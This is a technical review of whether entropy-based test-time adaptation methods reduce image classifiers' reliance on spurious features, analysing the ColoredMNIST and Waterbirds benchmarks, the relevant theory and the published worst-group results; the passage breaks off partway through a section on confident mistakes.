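# Does test-time adaptation correct spurious correlations? The evidence from ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds

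## Test-time adaptation, the two datasets and the measure of success

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning methods that update a trained model, or its outputs, using the unlabelled data the model receives in use. These methods are commonly tested on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial noise, blur and weather effects, where the aim is to recover the accuracy lost to those effects. Spurious correlations cause a different kind of failure. If nearly every gull and duck in the training photographs appears over water, a classifier can do well by recognising water, but it will then misclassify a duck in a wood. A method that copes with blur may not reduce that reliance on the background. Much of the evidence on whether adaptation can do so comes from two image datasets, Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST.

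The background in this example is a spurious attribute: a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Crossing the attribute with the label divides a dataset into groups, so two types of bird and two types of background make four. An example is aligned if its attribute follows the pairing that was common in training, and conflicting if it does not. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*, define the change that exposes the problem. Write Y for the label, Z for the spurious attribute and X for the image. A test distribution Q differs from the training distribution P by a correlation shift when

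Q(Y) = P(Y) and Q(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Y, Z).

Under these conditions, waterbirds are as common at test time as in training, and a waterbird on land looks the same as it did in training. Only Q(Z | Y), how often each attribute value occurs with each label, changes. Each test image may look ordinary on its own, whereas blur makes every image look unusual.

### What an adaptation method may use

A test-time adaptation method updates the source model, the trained model before any adaptation, using test images without their labels, usually in small batches and without access to the training data. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), which introduced the DeYO method, describes the usual routine, in which the model predicts on a batch of images and then uses the same images once for an update. Its experiments update only the normalisation layers, a small part of the network that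 rescales its internal signals, and normally use batches of 64 images. Because there are no labels, most methods, including the well-known Tent, use entropy minimisation, which makes the model's predictions on the test data more confident.

Two related settings are less restrictive than test-time adaptation. Test-time training changes the original training stage to prepare the model for later updates, so it cannot be applied to a model that someone else has already trained. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the setting of *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026), the method has access to the labelled training data and the unlabelled test data at the same time.

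This report counts two borderline methods as test-time adaptation, but both start with information that Tent lacks, and any comparison has to allow for that. EATA, one of the standard entropy-based methods, needs some source data for a term that limits how far the model drifts. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) leaves the network unchanged at test time and reweights its outputs, but its model must first be trained with group labels, which give each training image's attribute as well as its class.

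### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. The label is waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) or landbird (every other species). The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds a land background.

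The training set has 4,795 images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land. Those 56 are 5% of the waterbirds, so the set has roughly 1,100 waterbirds and 3,700 landbirds. These totals give approximate sizes for the other groups.

| Group | Training images | Share of training | Test images | Share of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 | 73% | 2,255 | 39% |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | 4% | 2,255 | 39% |
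| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1% | 642 | 11% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 22% | 642 | 11% |

In the test set, half the images in each class have a land background and half have a water background. The correlation between bird and background therefore falls from about 0.87 in the training set to zero. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images and 22% of the test images, so the dataset comes close to meeting the first condition in the definition by Yi and colleagues. A model that used only the background would score 50% on the test images, because it would classify every aligned image correctly and every conflicting one incorrectly.

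Sagawa and colleagues balanced the test set because a 95% split would have left too few rare images to measure. They also balanced the validation set, the held-out images that researchers use to choose settings such as the learning rate. They point out that in a real application the validation set would probably be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning for the rare groups harder and noisier.

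### ColoredMNIST

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits in shades of grey. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) turned it into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9, and coloured each digit red or green. The recipe has three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label from its digit.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one that counts.
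3. Choose the colour that matches the final label, then flip the colour with probability p.

The two training sets, or environments, have p = 0.2 and p = 0.1, and the test set has p = 0.9. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the recipe, each training environment has 30,000 images and the test set has 10,000. With balanced classes, the correlation between colour and label is 1 − 2p, or 0.6 and 0.8 in training and −0.8 at test. This reversal is a harsher change than the one in Waterbirds, where the correlation only disappears.

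The second step is easy to overlook, but it makes colour a better guide to the label than shape during training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the task to two bits of input, one for the digit's shape and one for its colour. The shape bit agrees with the final label 75% of the time, and the colour bit agrees 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the environment. When the two disagree in training, colour is more likely to be right, so the rule with the lowest training error follows colour and ignores shape. That rule is right for 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Real networks come fairly close to these figures. In the 2019 experiments, ordinary training for the lowest average loss, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. A network that saw only grey images reached 73.0% at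 test. No classifier that relies on shape alone can be expected to beat 75%, because a quarter of the labels contradict the shape.

DeYO uses a simpler version of ColoredMNIST, with a single training flip rate instead of two environments. It assigns colours by class, then flips them for 20% of training images and 90% of test images. The paper describes its test data as having "minimal or no spurious correlation", which is true of Waterbirds. In ColoredMNIST, however, the stated rates give a correlation between colour and class of 0.6 in training and −0.8 at test, so the test correlation is strong and reversed.

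The description of this version mentions no label noise. If the labels are clean, shape predicts the class perfectly in training and colour predicts it only 80% of the time, so the best rule on the training data is to use shape. A network that still relies on colour would do so because colour is easier to learn, which is how Sun and colleagues explain the shortcut in their own version. The maximum accuracy of a shape classifier would rise from 75% to 100%, and the network would have a reason to learn the shapes during training. An adaptation method would therefore have more useful features to draw on than in the 2019 original.

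The published scores suggest that the labels were clean. Average accuracy after adaptation with DeYO is 78.24%, whereas a classifier using shape alone would reach only about 75% on noisy labels. This is not conclusive, because a model that had reversed its association between colour and label could also exceed 75%.

The averages also seem inconsistent with the stated rates. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports a worst-group accuracy of 6.23% and an average of 63.77% for MEMO, a method that adapts to each image using many altered copies of it. At the stated rates, each of the two conflicting groups holds about 45% of the test images, so if one of them scores 6.23%, the average over all images cannot exceed 0.45 × 6.23 + 0.55 × 100, or about 58%. The reported average may be a plain mean of the four group accuracies, or the test colours may have been closer to balanced than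 the stated rate implies, which would fit the remark about minimal correlation. The figures would also fit if the worst group were one of the small aligned ones, but a model that relies on colour should find those easiest. Under any of these explanations, the averages from this version are not directly comparable with the 17.1% from 2019.

Other versions of ColoredMNIST differ in other ways. Sun and colleagues train on one strong correlation and test on 21 mixtures that run from full correlation one way to full correlation the other. They report the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, rather than accuracy. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a variant that creates the correlation by selection, keeping most of the images whose colour matches the label and few of the rest. The correct answer for a given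 coloured image is then the same in every environment. In the 2019 original it can change, because colour carries real information about a noisy label and that information changes at test. If the labels in DeYO's version are clean, the correct answer stays the same there too.

"ColoredMNIST" thus refers to several problems of different difficulty, and a score means little without the flip rates and the label noise. Waterbirds has varied less. Both remain in use, and Kim and colleagues tested on them in 2026.

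### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Suppose a model classifies the Waterbirds test set with these accuracies: 99% for landbirds on land, 80% for landbirds on water, 60% for waterbirds on land and 95% for waterbirds on water. Its average over the 5,794 images is

(2,255 × 99 + 2,255 × 80 + 642 × 60 + 642 × 95) / 5,794 = 86.8%.

Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 60%. The average accuracy is still fairly high because that group holds only 11% of the images.

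Suppose an adaptation method then raises accuracy on landbirds on water from 80% to 90% and lowers it on waterbirds on land from 60% to 50%. Average accuracy rises to 89.6%, because the first group is three and a half times the size of the second, while worst-group accuracy falls to 50%. The method improves the average even though it does worse on waterbirds on land, the rarest combination in training and the one where the background misled the model most.

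On ColoredMNIST, average accuracy over all test images can be even more misleading. Suppose a model uses only colour, and adaptation reverses its rule so that it gives each colour the opposite label. With 90% of test colours flipped, its accuracy rises from 10% to 90%, although it relies on colour exactly as much as before. Its worst-group accuracy stays at zero because it now misclassifies the aligned examples instead of the conflicting ones.

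Sun and colleagues would not count every such adjustment as a fault. They argue that an attribute can carry useful information about the population a model now serves, as a patient's background does about the likelihood of a disease, and that a model that tracks the new correlation can be more accurate than one that ignores the attribute. Tracking the correlation is reasonable if the aim is accuracy on one known population. Reducing the model's reliance on the attribute is a different aim, and a rise in average accuracy could reflect either.

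Correcting the reliance should therefore raise accuracy on the minority groups, the ones that were rare in training. Worst-group accuracy is the usual summary, and on these datasets the worst group for an unadapted model is normally a minority group. However, a method that improved the model evenly on every image would also raise worst-group accuracy, so the gap between groups of the same class is a useful second check. In the example above, accuracy on landbirds falls 19 points when the background changes from land to water, and accuracy on waterbirds falls 35 when it changes from water to land. Yi and colleagues build a measure on this idea by taking the largest difference in loss between values of the attribute within each class, then averaging over the classes. With errors counted as the loss, the measure is about 23 points in the example. It should shrink if the model relies less on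 the background and so does better on the conflicting groups, but it can also shrink if the model merely gets worse on the aligned groups.

Published averages for Waterbirds are also calculated in different ways. Sagawa and colleagues compute the accuracy of each group on the balanced test set, then weight the groups by their share of the training set. This estimates how the model would do on data like those it trained on. Landbirds on land count for 73% of the result instead of 39%, and waterbirds on land for about 1% instead of 11%. The model with the 86.8% average gets 96.9% by this method, and the harmful adaptation would change that only slightly, to 97.2%. Some later papers use this weighting and others use the plain average over the test images, so two averages for the same dataset can differ by ten points with no difference between the models.

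Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how the source model was trained, though not on the weights. With ordinary training to convergence, Sagawa and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% and a reweighted average of 97.3%. When they stopped after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. The unadapted model in the DeYO experiments has a worst-group accuracy of 64.90%. Sun and colleagues report 85.78% before adaptation, about 21 points higher, for ordinary training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Reaching 75% after adaptation would be a clear success for the DeYO model, but a clear failure for a model that started at 85.78%. The informative comparison is therefore between a model's scores before and after adaptation within one experiment.

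## What theory says about entropy minimisation and spurious attributes

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. If a two-class model gives one of the classes probability p, the entropy of its prediction is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The entropy of a binary prediction is highest when the predicted probability p is 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. The formula contains no label, so a step that lowers entropy moves p further towards whichever of 0 or 1 is already closer, whether or not the prediction is correct. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) similarly states that, with many classes, minimising entropy raises the probability of the most likely class and lowers the combined probability of the rest. Whether this helps the minority groups depends on which features the model uses to make its predictions.

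### The update in a classifier with two features

*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* derives the update for a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each feature value v by a weight θ and adds up the products to get a score a, called the logit. The probability of class +1 is p = 1/(1 + e^−a), and the pseudo-label ŷ is +1 if the logit is positive and −1 otherwise. By the chain rule, the slope of the entropy with respect to one weight is the product of three terms:

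- dH/dp = log((1 − p)/p), which equals −a
- dp/da = p(1 − p)
- da/dθ = v

Gradient descent moves against the slope. With learning rate η, each weight therefore changes by

η × ŷ × C × v, where C = |a| × p(1 − p).

The update raises a weight if its feature has the same sign as the pseudo-label and lowers it if the sign is opposite. It does not use the true label. C, which sets the size of the step, is zero when the model gives both classes equal probability, peaks at about 0.22 when the model is 82% confident, and shrinks as confidence rises further.

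A bird classifier with two features, shape and background, illustrates the consequences. Shape is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and background is +1 for water and −1 for land. The two features conflict in half the test images, as in Waterbirds. The table gives the steps for a waterbird at a learning rate of 1. A landbird produces the same steps because its features and pseudo-label both change sign.

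| Weights (shape, background) | Waterbird on | Logit | C | Step on shape | Step on background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | water | +3 | 0.136 | +0.136 | +0.136 |
| 1, 2 | land | −1 | 0.197 | −0.197 | +0.197 |
| 2, 1 | water | +3 | 0.136 | +0.136 | +0.136 |
| 2, 1 | land | +1 | 0.197 | +0.197 | −0.197 |

With weights of 1 on shape and 2 on background, the model misclassifies every conflicting image. The average adaptation step lowers the shape weight by about 0.03 and raises the background weight by about 0.17, so the model relies more on the background. With the weights swapped, the model classifies every image correctly, and the average step raises the shape weight by about 0.17 and lowers the background weight by about 0.03.

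In general, aligned images move both weights by the same amount, while conflicting images raise the larger weight and lower the smaller one. The gap between the weights therefore widens if some test images conflict. The classification of a conflicting image depends only on which weight is larger, so in this model adaptation never changes a prediction. A classifier that starts at 50% accuracy because it follows the background stays at 50% and becomes more confident.

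The share of conflicting images still affects how much the model relies on the background. If 5% conflict, as in the Waterbirds training set, the model with weights 2 and 1 takes average steps of +0.14 on shape and +0.12 on background. The background weight now grows, and proportionally faster than the shape weight. It falls only if more than about 41% of the test images conflict.

### Which images do harm

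The same paper uses the update rule to say which test images are bad to learn from. It calls an image harmful if an update on it narrows the difference between the average logits of the two classes. Its Proposition 1 states that an image x is harmful under entropy minimisation if

ŷ × v(x) · (average of v over class +1 − average of v over class −1) < 0,

where v(x) is the list of the image's feature values and the averages run over the test set.

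An update on x changes the weights by ηŷC times v(x), so the logit of any other test image x′ changes by ηŷC times the dot product of v(x) and v(x′). Averaging this change over each class and subtracting one average from the other gives ηC times the expression above. Since ηC is positive, the difference has the same sign as the expression.

In ColoredMNIST, a correct prediction can be harmful. Colour is 1 if it is the one that went with class +1 in training and 0 otherwise. At test, 10% of class +1 and 90% of class −1 have that colour, so the class difference in colour is −0.8. In the 2019 version of the dataset, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, so the class difference in shape is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the shape and colour of a class +1 image both point to class +1, the model should classify it correctly and with confidence. But the expression equals 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the image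 is harmful. The update raises the colour weight along with the shape weight, and on this test set a higher colour weight moves the average logits of the classes in the wrong direction. With clean labels, the class difference in shape rises to 1 and the same image scores +0.2, which is harmless, but an image with a shape value below 0.8 would still be harmful.

Low entropy therefore does not guarantee that an image is safe to learn from, so the paper adds a second filter, PLPD, which tests whether a prediction depends on the object's shape. The proposition gives only the direction of the effect, not its size. In a linear classifier, an image classified with 99.9% confidence has a C of about 0.007, roughly a thirtieth of the peak, so a single very confident mistake does little damage. The harm has to build up over many images or come from a method that gives confident images extra weight.

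On Waterbirds, the criterion does not detect reliance on the background. The test backgrounds are balanced, so the average background is about the same for both classes and the background term drops out. The difference between the classes' average logits then depends only on shape, however large the background weight becomes.

Accuracy on minority groups would still fall. If a model starts with weights of 2 on shape and 1 on background, and a series of updates on aligned images raises both by 1, the difference between the average logits grows from 4 to 6, which the criterion counts as an improvement. But if a waterbird on land is partly hidden, so that its shape registers at only 0.6, its logit falls from 2 × 0.6 − 1 = +0.2 to 3 × 0.6 − 2 = −0.2, and the model now classifies it as a landbird.

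A theorem by Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, supplies the missing term. It concerns training, with no adaptation involved, but it applies to any linear classifier on top of a network's features. In the usual case, where a minority group is the worst group, its error is

Φ(½ × spurious term − ½ × core term),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spurious term measures how strongly the classifier's weights follow the difference between backgrounds within a class. The core term measures how strongly they follow the difference between classes on the same background. Neither depends on how many test images each group has, so balancing the backgrounds does not make the spurious term disappear. If shape and background vary independently within each group with a variance of 1, the formula puts worst-group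 error at 33% for weights of 2 and 1, and at 39% for weights of 3 and 2.

### A proof that self-training can remove the attribute

In the two-feature classifier above, every background is fully land or fully water and every shape is equally clear, so adaptation can draw only on the model's existing preference. Real images vary more, and *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that under certain conditions this variation lets a model learn, without any labels, to ignore a spurious attribute. Self-training means training a model on its own predictions, and it includes both pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation. The paper shows that the two give identical updates in its setting if the pseudo-labels are refreshed after every step.

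The theory again concerns a linear classifier with two classes. One set of features, the signal, determines the label. The spurious features were correlated with the label in training, but in the test data they are normally distributed with mean zero and independent of both the label and the signal. The proof replaces entropy with exp(−|a|), a simpler function of the logit a with a similar shape. It also rescales the weights to a fixed length after each step, so only the size of the signal weights relative to the spurious weights matters.

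Chen and colleagues begin with two cases in which self-training fails. In the first, the classifier gives the signal no weight. Raising the spurious weight then moves every prediction away from zero and lowers the loss, so the classifier relies more on the spurious attribute. In the second, the classifier is correct and extremely confident on most images but undecided on a few. The loss is almost flat for the confident images, so the update depends mainly on the undecided ones, which increase the spurious weight. Self-training can therefore fail even when average entropy starts low.

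To rule out these cases, the main theorem makes two groups of assumptions:

- **The data.** The signal is a mixture of well-separated clusters. Each cluster has a single peak and is neither too wide nor too narrow, so that there is a continuum between confident and undecided images.
- **The source model.** It already classifies the test data fairly accurately, its signal weights have a length of at least 0.5 out of 1, and the spurious features contribute little to its logits.

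Under these assumptions, the norm of the spurious weights shrinks to any chosen ε > 0 in a number of steps that grows only with log(1/ε). With a finite sample, this holds with probability 1 − δ if there are on the order of (1/ε⁴) × log(1/δ) unlabelled examples.

The proof treats the spurious features as noise. The signal gives an image a logit of μ, and the spurious features scatter the final logit a around μ with standard deviation σ. The loss exp(−|a|) is convex away from zero, so scatter there raises the average loss, and shrinking the spurious weights reduces σ and lowers the loss. The curve peaks at zero, so for images with a small μ, scatter lowers the average loss and the spurious weights tend to grow. For every σ there is a threshold for μ beyond which an image contributes to shrinking the spurious weights. If enough images lie beyond it, each step shrinks those weights, which lowers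 the threshold, and the process continues.

The bird classifier can show both outcomes when some shapes are less clear than others. In this example, its weights are 2 on shape and 1.3 on background. Clear birds have a shape value of 1 or −1, and unclear birds have 0.6 or −0.6. The background conflicts with the shape in half the images of each kind. The model classifies all the clear birds correctly but misclassifies the unclear birds on conflicting backgrounds, because 2 × 0.6 is only 1.2, less than the background's 1.3.

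If 20% of the birds are unclear, the model starts at 90% accuracy. Two steps of entropy minimisation on the whole test set, with a learning rate of 1, move the shape and background weights to about 2.24 and 1.29. The shape of an unclear bird then contributes 1.34, enough to outweigh the background, and accuracy reaches 100%. If 80% are unclear, the model starts at 60%, and the first step moves the weights to about 2.06 and 1.38. This pushes the unclear birds on conflicting backgrounds further from the right answer, and with enough steps the model misclassifies the clear ones too. Self-training makes the feature that dominates in most images dominate in the rest, so it corrects the conflicting examples only if shape already outweighs background in most of them.

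The formal conditions are much stricter than "most". With the constant Chen and colleagues suggest, the spurious features' contribution to the logit may have a standard deviation of at most 0.17. For a special case with a single signal feature, they prove that self-training reaches the best possible classifier if the source model's error on the test data before adaptation is below a threshold. The threshold depends on the variances, but by their formula it never exceeds about 0.8%.

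These conditions are sufficient but may be far from necessary. In a simulation with two signal features and two spurious ones, the source model started at 95.9%, well below that level. Entropy minimisation raised its score to 97.5%, the best possible, and cut the weights on the spurious features from 0.33 to zero.

### Tests of the theory on coloured digits and faces

Chen and colleagues also trained neural networks on two versions of coloured MNIST and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They first trained the networks on data with a strong correlation, then continued with entropy minimisation on unlabelled data from the test distribution and measured average accuracy on held-out images.

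| Task | Correlation in training | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits, colour as the attribute | 95% of images | 82% | 91% |
| Ten digits, colour as the attribute | 97% of images | 72% | 67% |
| Two groups of digits, colour as the attribute | 80% of images | 94% | 96% |
| Gender, hair colour as the attribute | all images | 81% | 88% |

The first two rows are the most informative, because the datasets differ only slightly. The colour scale is divided into tenths, one for each digit. In training, 95% or 97% of the images take a colour from their digit's tenth, and the others take a random colour. In the test data all colours are random. With the correlation at 97% instead of 95%, the source model was ten percentage points less accurate, and self-training lowered accuracy by five points instead of raising it by nine. The network trained at 97% had 98% accuracy on data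 like its training set, so ordinary test scores would not have revealed the failure. The runs also differed in length, with 300 passes of self-training through the data at 95% and 50 at 97%, but the change is in the direction the theory predicts.

On the two-group task, the researchers tested the mechanism as well as accuracy. They recoloured each test digit 1,000 times and recorded how the network's output varied. Under the theory, self-training should keep each digit's average output on the same side of zero, move it further from zero, and reduce how much the output varies with colour. This pattern held for 9,251 of the 10,000 test digits. Self-training corrected the classification of 349 digits and made 86 correct classifications wrong. The predicted pattern accounts for 271 of the corrections, which is direct evidence that the network relied less on colour.

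The CelebA result goes beyond the theorem in one respect, because the correlation between gender and hair colour was partly reversed at test time, whereas the theorem assumes no correlation there. The training photographs showed only blond men and non-blond women, while the unlabelled photographs kept the dataset's natural mix, in which blond hair is more common among women. Most of the predictions that self-training corrected were for blond women, non-blond men, and people with hats or unusual hairstyles. However, the network also kept training on the labelled source photographs during self-training, which test-time adaptation normally rules out.

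The digit experiments are closer to test-time adaptation, but they still give the model far more opportunity to learn. The network trained for up to 300 passes over about 30,000 unlabelled digits and was then tested on different digits, whereas a method such as Tent uses each batch only once. Chen and colleagues also report only averages across groups, so the minority groups' share of the gain is unknown.

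### Are the conditions realistic?

*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* objects that this theory's setting is hard to regard as practical, because the theory assumes that the spurious feature is absent from the test data and that the source model is accurate.

The objection overstates the first condition, because the theorem allows the attribute to be present in every test image as long as it is unrelated to the label. The balanced Waterbirds test set meets this condition, but ColoredMNIST does not, because its correlation is reversed. Outside benchmarks, it is doubtful that the condition holds, because test data often keep some of the correlation found in training. The two-feature classifier suggests that reliance on the background can then grow even in a model that gives more weight to shape.

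The second condition is the more serious obstacle. In the worst group of the DeYO experiments on Waterbirds, the most confident quarter of the unadapted model's predictions had the lowest accuracy. High confidence in that group therefore seems to come from the background, and according to the theory, self-training does harm in this situation. The entropy-based methods did lower worst-group accuracy on this model. Its average accuracy before adaptation was 83%, close to the 82% from which Chen and colleagues' network improved, but the two figures do not indicate equally good use of shape, because that network had to choose among ten classes and a Waterbirds model can score 50% from the background alone.

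Checking either condition also requires test labels, so the theory can explain why adaptation helped or failed but gives little basis for deciding beforehand whether to adapt.

### Better starting points and a second model

*Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) examines where a good enough starting point might come from. It analyses a similar linear problem, in which the spurious features predict the label perfectly in training and are unrelated to it at test. Its running example has 20 spurious features with a combined strength of about 4.5 in the training data, against 0.5 for the real signal. Ordinary training on such data produces a classifier that relies heavily on the spurious features, and self-training that starts from this classifier can fail.

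Their remedy is contrastive pretraining, which teaches a network, without labels, to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. In the analysis, this strengthens the signal relative to the spurious features without removing them. A classifier trained on the new representation still uses the spurious features, but it is accurate enough for self-training to remove that reliance. Test-time adaptation can benefit from such pretraining but cannot supply it. On eight benchmarks, which did not include Waterbirds or ColoredMNIST, average accuracy was 57.0% with self-training alone, 62.4% with contrastive pretraining alone and 67.6% with both. But the pretraining used unlabelled data from the test distribution. When the researchers left those data out, adding self-training brought the average only to about the level of contrastive pretraining alone.

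More recently, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed how the mix of groups in unlabelled data affects learning from pseudo-labels. In their setting, a weak teacher model labels data for a stronger, separately pretrained student. The teacher learns from labelled data and the student from unlabelled data, and the share of minority groups may differ between the two datasets. If the two models represent the spurious attribute in unrelated ways, the part of the student's error that comes from the spurious correlation grows with the square of that difference.

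In Waterbirds, minority groups make up 5% of the training set, so on minority images this part of the teacher's error is proportional to (1 − 0.05)², or 0.90. The factor falls to (0.5 − 0.05)², or 0.20, for a student trained on balanced unlabelled data, and to zero for a student trained on unlabelled data as skewed as the training set. As predicted, in experiments on Waterbirds and three other datasets, the student's advantage over a teacher trained on skewed data shrank as the unlabelled data became more balanced.

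This is consistent with Chen and colleagues, for whom test data without the correlation are the favourable case, because the two theories assume different sources of labels. Liu and colleagues use a fixed teacher that is least reliable on minority images, so a student trained on a balanced dataset learns more of the teacher's mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' theory, the model relabels the data as it improves, so early mistakes can disappear. Liu and colleagues' theorem also predicts no gain for a model that acts as its own teacher, because it assumes least-squares fitting, and refitting a linear model to its own outputs returns the same model. The theorem predicts improvement only when there is a second model with better features, and test-time adaptation has no such model.

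Liu and colleagues also found that the student did better when they retrained it only on its most confident images. With a skewed teacher and balanced unlabelled data, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 8.6 points over retraining on all the images. They attribute part of the gain to the filter removing minority images more often than others. If a model adapts to its own predictions, the effect of such a filter would depend on the model's starting point. In the two-feature classifier, only conflicting images can reduce the weight on the background, and only if the model already favours shape. Removing them would slow the correction in a model that favours shape and slow the damage in one that favours the background.

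## What entropy-based adaptation does to the minority groups

The theory covers only the gradient step that lowers entropy. In networks with batch normalisation, most adaptation methods also recalculate the statistics that the network uses to rescale its internal signals. A loss of accuracy on the minority groups could come from either change.

### What each method changes

Batch normalisation treats each channel separately, a channel being roughly one feature that the network has learned to detect. For a channel with value z, the layer outputs

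γ × (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, γ and β are learned parameters, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A trained network normally uses the mean and variance from its training data. According to *NOTE* (2022), adaptation methods for these networks instead calculate both from the current test batch.

The simplest method recomputes the normalisation statistics on test data. It takes no gradient step and leaves γ, β and all other learned parameters unchanged. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) explains that normalising with test statistics removes a shift if the shift alters only the mean and variance of the features. Blur and noise come close to meeting this condition because they alter every image in a similar way. Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Test-Time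 Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found that new statistics alone raised average accuracy by 22.6 points on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs, and by 13.5 points on ImageNet-C. The method helped less with natural shifts, such as the one from photographs to clip art.

Tent (2021) adds a gradient step. It normalises each batch with that batch's statistics, averages the entropy of the predictions, and moves γ and β in the direction that lowers this average. The new values carry over to the next batch, so the changes accumulate.

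EATA (2022) takes the same kind of step but learns only from images whose entropy is below a threshold, and gives extra weight to those the model is most confident about. Its usual threshold is 0.4 × ln C for C classes. With two classes, an image passes only if the model is at least 92% confident. A penalty also keeps the parameters close to their original values.

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) introduced SAR, which also starts with an entropy filter. SAR then looks for the small change to the parameters that would raise the entropy most, calculates the gradient at that point, and applies it to the original parameters. This steers the model towards regions where small parameter changes have little effect on the entropy, so a few bad updates do less damage. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* counts how many of 50,000 noisy ImageNet photographs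 each method uses. Tent learned from all of them and EATA from 19,085. SAR used 18,608 for its first gradient and 12,491 for its second.

MEMO (2022) adapts to one image at a time. It makes 64 randomly altered copies of the image, averages the model's predictions on them, and updates the model to lower the entropy of that average, which favors predictions that are confident and consistent across the copies. These updates do not carry over to later images. MEMO took more than eight hours on the noisy photographs, compared with 86 seconds for Tent.

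SENTRY was designed for unsupervised domain adaptation, where labelled training data is also available. It checks whether the model's prediction for an image is consistent across several random alterations of that image. If it is, SENTRY lowers the prediction's entropy, and if not, it raises it. It also uses pseudo-labels to balance the classes. For test-time use, the DeYO paper removed the part of SENTRY's loss that needs true labels.

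### Scores on the two datasets

The DeYO comparison covered all five gradient-based methods on ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds. The source models were a ResNet-18 for the digits, trained for 20 passes through the data, and a larger ResNet-50 for the birds, trained for 200. Both are standard image networks with batch normalisation, and each method adapted them in batches of 64.

| Method | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
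|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 63.40 | 20.05 | 83.16 | 64.90 |
| Tent | 57.06 | 9.80 | 82.95 | 54.14 |
| EATA | 60.81 | 17.98 | 82.38 | 52.38 |
| SAR | 58.37 | 12.36 | 82.60 | 53.41 |
| MEMO | 63.77 | 6.23 | 82.34 | 50.47 |
| SENTRY | 63.23 | 15.78 | 85.77 | 60.90 |

All five methods lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets. Faulty implementations probably don't explain the drop, at least for the four methods also tested on ImageNet-C, because all four improved on the unadapted model there. The unadapted model averaged 18.0%, MEMO 23.9%, Tent 43.1%, SAR 43.9% and EATA 47.8%.

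Average accuracy on Waterbirds barely reflects the damage to the worst group. Tent lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 11 points but the average by only 0.2. SENTRY lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.0 points but raised the average by 2.6, so someone who saw only the averages would conclude that it had helped and was the best of the five methods.

### Which groups lost accuracy

When worst-group accuracy falls, at least one group has lost at least that much accuracy. On ColoredMNIST, every group scored at least 20.05% before adaptation and one scored 9.80% after Tent, so that group, which the table does not identify, lost at least 10 points.

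Each conflicting group holds about 45% of the test images and each aligned group about 5%. If the unadapted model's worst group was a conflicting one, the rest of the images averaged

(63.40 − 0.45 × 20.05) / 0.55 = 98.9%.

The model would then have classified one class of conflicting digits almost perfectly while getting four-fifths of the other class wrong. If the worst group was an aligned one, the rest averaged

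(63.40 − 0.05 × 20.05) / 0.95 = 65.7%,

and the model did worst on digits with the familiar colour, which is unlikely if it relied on colour. The first reading fails for SENTRY, as it did for MEMO, because the remaining images would have to average about 102%.

*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* does not report per-group accuracies for ColoredMNIST, which would settle the matter. The most likely of the explanations suggested earlier is that the average is a plain mean of the four groups. If so, and if the aligned groups scored close to 100%, the two conflicting groups would have scored about 20% and 34% before adaptation, and 10% and 18% after Tent. We would expect these scores from a model that relied on colour before adaptation and relied on it more afterwards.

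If the reported Waterbirds averages are over all test images, the worst group after adaptation must have been one of the two waterbird groups, almost certainly waterbirds on land, the rarest combination in training. Each landbird group holds 39% of the test images, so if one of them had scored 54.14% after Tent, the average could not have exceeded 82.2%. The reported average is 82.95%. The same calculation rules out the landbird groups for the other four methods. If these averages are also plain means of the four group accuracies, the worst group could have been either landbirds or waterbirds.

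### Confident mistakes in the worst group

The DeYO paper blames the reliance on entropy, based on three analyses of the Waterbirds model before adaptation. The first found that the most confident quarter of predictions in the worst group was the least accurate.

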